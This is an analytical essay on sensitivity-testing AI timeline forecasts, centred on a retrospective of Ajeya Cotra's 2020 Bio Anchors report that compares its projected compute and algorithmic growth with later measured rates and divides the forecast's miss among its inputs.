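A fair test should start with realistic ranges. Nosbisch (2025), in *Implementing GAO Best Practices*, advises cost estimators to document the sources of their ranges and not to use arbitrary percentages above and below the estimate. Past misses are the best source for these ranges. Kokotajlo's estimate of the time-horizon doubling time fell by 27% in about four months, so a range of 10% either way would have been far too narrow. If there are no records of past misses, GAO suggests treating an expert's lowest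 and highest values as the 15th and 85th percentiles. By that rule, an expert's range of 0.35 to 0.65 OOM a year for algorithmic improvement implies a standard deviation of about 0.15.

The tester should then draw the errors together. When a trend in capability is better known than its causes, the tester can draw the total growth of effective compute and the share due to compute, then calculate the two growth rates from those. In the forecast with two growth rates, independent draws with a standard deviation of 0.095 for the total and 14 percentage points for the share reproduce a correlation of almost exactly −0.8. Links that operate in the future, such as the effect of compute on experiments, should stay in the equations, because including them in the draws as well would count them twice.

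Some runs should also include errors that all shift the forecast in the same direction. A forecaster who is generally optimistic about AI could overestimate the growth of both compute and algorithms and underestimate the requirement. People outside the forecasting team could probably choose these errors better. Nosbisch notes that independent cost estimates tend to be more conservative and less affected by an organisation's biases, and GAO advises interviewing experts without a senior figure present.

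Finally, the tester should repeat the whole test with different equations. METR notes that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, could move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model doesn't use time horizons and assumes AI never automates every research task, so it would be a useful second model to test, provided the tester compares dates for the same milestone.

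The table shows the results of a small version of this test on the forecast with two growth rates. Each rate has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the errors are independent except in the second row. The last column gives the median if the training requirement is ten times higher.

| Version of the test | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | 50% chance, requirement ten times higher |
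|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred errors | 4.7 years | 6 years | 8.2 years | 7 years |
| Centred errors with a correlation of 0.8 | 4.4 years | 6 years | 9.4 years | 7 years |
| Both growth rates overestimated by 0.1 OOM a year | 5.6 years | 7.5 years | 11.4 years | 8.8 years |
| Growth of both halves after year 3 | 6.4 years | 9 years | 13.5 years | 11 years |

In a test with only centred errors, a tenfold mistake about the requirement would appear to shift the forecast by 1 year. If growth halves after year 3, the same mistake shifts it by 2 years. The slowdown itself adds 3 years to the median, more than the bias in the growth rates or the mistake about the requirement, and it would not have shown up in any of the centred draws.

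A forecaster who wants to know how wrong a model is, and not just how far its forecast moves, has to run it from a past date and compare the result with what happened. Kwa would like to do this with METR's model but thinks it probably isn't feasible, because the model mainly describes automated AI research and there was very little of that before 2025. Forecasts that depend mostly on the growth of compute and algorithms are easier to check, because both have several years of records.

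## Comparing a 2020 forecast with what happened

The forecast in Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report depends mostly on the growth of compute and algorithms. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls finishing most of the work around July 2020, a month after OpenAI released GPT-3. Her milestone hasn't arrived yet, so we can't measure the forecast's error in years, but we can compare the growth rates she projected with the growth that followed and see how the measured rates change the date.

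### The forecast

Cotra forecast when someone could first afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Actually building it would take somewhat longer. She estimated the training requirement in six ways, which she called anchors:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does while a person grows up.
- Three neural-network anchors assume an AI system of roughly brain size. They differ in the "horizon", which is roughly how long the system must work on something before its trainers can tell whether it did well. The short horizon runs from a second to about 17 minutes, the long one lasts years, and the medium one is in between.
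- The genome anchor assumes a system with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- The evolution anchor is the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history. Nearly all of it comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms.

She gave these anchors 90% of the probability between them. The other 10% covered the possibility that they were all far too low.

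Cotra assumed that the FLOP a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years and that companies would spend much more on training. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a total gain of 2 to 5 orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's earlier review reported the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

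### Expected and measured growth

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model with growth rates that Epoch AI had since measured. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used the comparison in his 2026 retrospective to judge Cotra's report as well. The table gives Alexander's figures as yearly growth factors. The expected growth of physical compute is the part of the expected total that doesn't come from algorithms.

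| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Over five years, growth of 3.6-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 600. Growth of 10.7-fold multiplies it by about 140,000.

Alexander credits Cotra and Davidson with coming close on spending and the price of compute, which few people did before the data centre boom. They left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was on algorithmic progress, which was 200% a year rather than the 30% they forecast.

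Crox's own figures are less favorable to Davidson. He estimates that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's model, against a measured 12-fold. Algorithms account for a factor of 1.3, which leaves physical compute growing only about 1.9-fold a year, while Crox uses a measured 4- to 5-fold. Alexander's expected total of 3.6 may fit Cotra's report better than Davidson's. It also equals Alexander's measured growth of physical compute, which could be a coincidence or a slip.

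### Why the algorithm estimate was too low

Cotra acknowledged that algorithmic progress was a weak part of her forecast. She wrote that, of her model's four main components, it was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about".

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The 2019 system needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. Cotra also had a colleague's summary of an older study of six other kinds of problem, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

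She then chose slower rates of algorithmic progress than Hernandez and Brown had found. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet test an algorithm on transformative AI, so progress there would have to be indirect. Transformative AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement, she thought. These arguments are sensible, and she warned that other people might reasonably adjust the figure in the opposite direction.

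The study's halving time of 16 months is equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 a year, compared with Cotra's 1.3 and the measured 3.0. Her estimate would therefore still have been much too low if she had used the study's result unchanged. In orders of magnitude, her adjustment accounts for roughly 30% of the error and the study for the other 70%.

Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's performance was an easy target. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on the task's difficulty, and is faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to improve. There was a hint of this in 2020. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had also found faster progress in some language systems and in some systems trained by trial and error.

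The measured value of 3.0 is also uncertain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year* looks at how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of AI capability falls. In the discussion below it, one participant calculates that it falls by a factor of 16 to 26 per year at three such levels. The participants disagree about how much these figures overstate the true rate, but one thinks threefold is too low. Catching up may also be easier than advancing the frontier, because a newer system can be trained on the outputs of a stronger one. If algorithms improve faster than threefold a year, Cotra's error was larger than the table shows.

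### Dividing the miss between the inputs

Alexander describes Cotra's forecast as crossing 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The table shows how long that takes under different corrections, first with Alexander's growth rates and then with those Crox gives for Davidson's model, taking 4 as the measured growth of physical compute.

| Growth rates we correct | Years, Alexander's figures | Years, Crox's figures |
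|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 30.2 |
| Everything except algorithms | 17.9 | 16.8 |
| Only algorithms | 13.1 | 15.8 |
| All | 11.7 | 11.1 |

With Alexander's figures, the errors in growth rates add about 10 years to the predicted wait. Correcting the error in algorithmic progress removes 8.5 of those years if it is done first and about 6 if it is done last. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley effects do, attributes about three quarters of the 10 years to that error.

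With Crox's figures, the same calculation attributes 6 to 14 of the 19 years to algorithms, averaging just over half. The error in algorithms is still the largest, but the error in physical compute is close behind. Whether one input dominated the forecast's error therefore depends on how well the forecaster predicted the growth of physical compute, and the published figures differ on that.

The simple division doesn't reproduce either forecast exactly. Adding 21.6 years to 2020 gives about 2042, ten years before Cotra's median. Some of the difference comes from her limits on algorithmic gains, because growth slows when algorithms reach them. In Davidson's model, growth speeds up once investors notice what AI can do, so his date is earlier than steady 2.5-fold growth would give.

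Correcting the yearly rate would not have been enough, because Cotra also limited the total gain from algorithms. At threefold a year, algorithms gain more than 6 OOMs in 13.1 years, but Cotra allowed at most 5, and only 3 for the medium-horizon anchor. Someone who entered the right rate in 2020 but kept the limits would have reached the medium-horizon limit in about six years, after which the forecast would have depended on physical compute alone.

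She also made a level error. In her 2022 update, she concluded that she had underestimated the FLOP a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. This error of about 1 OOM adds 1.8 years to the wait at the growth she expected and 1 year at the measured growth. Despite its size, it affected the forecast much less than the error about algorithms did.

### The training requirement

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox enters Epoch's numbers. Crox also lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, so this result doesn't confirm that growth was the whole problem. He gives the forecast dates for each change.

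| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is the average of his scenarios, which allow for slower growth later. Faster growth shortens the forecast by about 5 years if applied first and 3 if applied second, while the lower requirement shortens it by 8 if applied first and 6 if applied second. In this model the requirement accounts for more of the change than all the growth rates together, so the rerun is weak evidence that algorithms alone caused the error.

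This doesn't prove that the old requirement was wrong, though. Epoch measured the growth rates, but nobody has measured the requirement. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's curve to calculate how much more effective compute full automation would take. He considers this the more debatable of his two changes. If Davidson's curve has the wrong shape, the new requirement is wrong.

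Alexander thinks Cotra's choice of anchors hardly affected her result, because the forecast barely changes if he keeps only the most plausible one, a brain-sized system with a horizon of hours to days. But he doesn't claim that the anchors were right. AI systems already do many tasks that take people hours, which rules out a horizon of seconds, while a horizon of years looks too long because people can split most projects into shorter pieces. The average came out near a sensible value, but he can't tell whether the method is good or Cotra was lucky.

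Critics on the forum LessWrong give him less credit for that average. They argue that estimating the requirement was the hard part of the problem, and that averaging several estimates helps only if each one has some connection to the truth. Two absurd estimates can average to a reasonable-looking number if one is far too high and the other far too low. One critic finds the nematode estimate damning because the amount of computation in worms has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build an AI, so we should doubt the other numbers the method produces too.

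The same critic accepts rough estimates in other settings. If you multiply five guesses that are each typically wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. That reasoning fails if one of the guesses has no basis.

This objection to the anchors seems fair, but it doesn't explain why the forecast now looks late. The measured growth rates bring the date forward by about ten years without any change to the requirement. An error in the requirement could still turn out to be serious. Six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year cover about 6 of the 12 orders of magnitude, which leaves a little under 6 more years. Fewer than 3 years remain if the true requirement is a thousand times lower, and more than 8 if it is a thousand times higher. We can't tell from the 2020 to 2026 record which requirement is right.

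Another problem with basing the compute requirement on brains is that a better training method can raise it. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law showed that training smaller systems on more data gets better results from the same compute. But Cotra had fixed the size of the system in advance by comparing it with a brain, and the new law meant training a system of that size on more data, so her requirement rose. A commenter on her update complained that it's odd for a more efficient way to train AI to push back its forecast arrival.

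### Could a sensitivity test have found the error?

Cotra told readers which inputs mattered most and published a version of the model that let them change those inputs. Alexander notes that this wasn't enough, because she still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. He quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Alexander suggests that if Cotra had used ranges, a formal analysis might have identified the crucial inputs.

 

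Given the evidence Cotra had, a simulation seems unlikely to have included the true halving time. The halving times she cited ranged from 13 to 36 months. With that range, and with physical compute growing as she expected, crossing 12 OOMs takes between 16.7 and 22.1 years. The measured halving time is less than 8 months, well below the cited range, so no simulation based on that range would have drawn it.

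By the same test, the compute requirement would also have seemed more important to study than algorithms, yet the measured error was in algorithms. With 2020 algorithms, the medians of her three brain-sized anchors run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. At the growth she expected, that range moves the date by between 12 and 13 years, while algorithms would have moved it by a little over 5. A sensitivity test is unreliable if its ranges are poor, and a forecaster is likely to choose a poor range for an input she has spent little time on.

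A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist came closer by reading the report critically, without needing a simulation. According to Astral Codex Ten, his main argument was that everything depended on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation. Moore's law turned out not to be the problem, but he also remarked that Cotra had based her algorithm forecast on one paper about image recognition, and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things".

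### What Cotra changed in 2022

If algorithms were the main error, we might expect Cotra's own revision to have started there. Her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040, roughly the same ten years, but mostly for other reasons:

- She lowered the bar. She had pictured AI that could do nearly all the work of remote employees, especially scientists. She now thought it enough to automate most AI research, since that AI could quickly develop the rest. If the last stage would take people ten years and AI made research ten times as fast, it would take one year.
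- She thought shorter horizons more plausible, because AI might speed up research without first learning new skills as efficiently as people do.
- She gave significant weight to a new anchor, in which a language model scaled up to about brain size would be sufficient.
- She expected profits from early AI to pay for more research, and AI to do some of that research itself.

Some readers see this as a sign that the date Cotra expected influenced her choice of inputs. They suspect that if she had started with the right rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted another input until the date looked respectable again. They don't accuse her of doing this on purpose. The 2022 changes at least show that a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date without changing the algorithm rate.

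Alexander doubts this explanation. Hernandez and Brown's study was almost the only one available, so Cotra had little freedom to choose a much higher number, and even a generous reading of the study would have left her forecast too late. This argument applies to her estimate of algorithmic progress but not to the bar or the horizons, which she had a great deal of freedom to choose.

Both critics and defenders of Cotra's model can cite Daniel Kokotajlo's experience with it. He recalls going through the spreadsheet at the time, replacing the inputs he disagreed with, and getting a median of about 2030. Critics argue that a model that can give 2030 or 2050 depending on its user adds nothing to the user's intuition. Kokotajlo replies that working with the model changed his intuition. Either way, his result shows that someone could use the formula without accepting a date in the 2050s.

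Cotra's revision and Alexander's recalculation each remove about ten years from the forecast, for largely different reasons. Part of Cotra's reduction comes from changing the target rather than correcting an error. She switched from forecasting AI that automates science to forecasting AI that automates AI research, which is easier to achieve. So far, only the growth rates can be compared with data.

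### Progress that doesn't fit one input

The attribution also assumes that algorithmic progress is separate from compute growth. If each OOM of compute growth produces about 0.35 OOM of apparent algorithmic progress, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, then a forecaster who underestimates compute growth will underestimate algorithmic progress too. Counting that part of the algorithmic error as an effect of compute makes little difference with Alexander's figures. With Crox's figures, it reduces the algorithms' share of the error in growth from about 53% to 37%, so physical compute becomes the larger error.

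Some recent progress may come from neither input, because since 2024 AI systems have improved partly by doing more computation while they answer, which Cotra's formula leaves out. Alexander considers this change too small to matter across 12 orders of magnitude. A LessWrong critic disagrees, pointing out that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Another reader replies that this kind of computation soon costs more than hiring people, which limits how far it can replace larger training runs.

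The critic's point resembles an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made against the original report. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. Alexander thinks the existing methods simply produced results sooner, but he grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

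### Averaging forecasts that share an error

Cotra's known errors in growth rates and in the starting price of compute all made her forecast date later, so they didn't offset each other. Averaging over six anchors can cancel compute requirements that are too high against ones that are too low, but it couldn't correct the rate of algorithmic progress, which was too low in every anchor.

The same is true of averaging across forecasters. If they share an error of *b* years, and each has an independent error that is typically *s* years, the average of *n* forecasts is typically wrong by

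√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

Suppose forecasters share an error of 8 years and each also has an independent error of 6 years. One forecaster is typically wrong by 10 years, the average of four by 8.5, and the average of a hundred by 8. Someone who estimated the uncertainty of that last average from the spread of the hundred forecasts would get less than a year, because the spread reflects only the independent errors.

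Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts shared more inputs than most. Both assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and Davidson took his requirement mostly from Cotra's report. Alexander gives their medians as 2053 and 2043. The average is 2048, which is later than Davidson's 2043, and both dates look late next to the current forecasts Alexander describes, which run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Adding one forecaster who had measured algorithmic progress in some other way would have improved the average more than adding many who relied on the same study.

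One person's successive forecasts can also share an error. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra admits she has an incentive to revise slowly, because a large change would make her earlier view look less reasonable. She had also seen AI progress faster on several benchmarks than forecasters had predicted. When a forecaster keeps revising in the same direction, the latest forecast probably hasn't moved far enough.

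Forecasts can also be too early. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Hans Moravec, who like Cotra compared computers with brains, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Someone who adjusted Cotra's forecast to correct for Moravec's first error would have moved it later, which would have made it less accurate.
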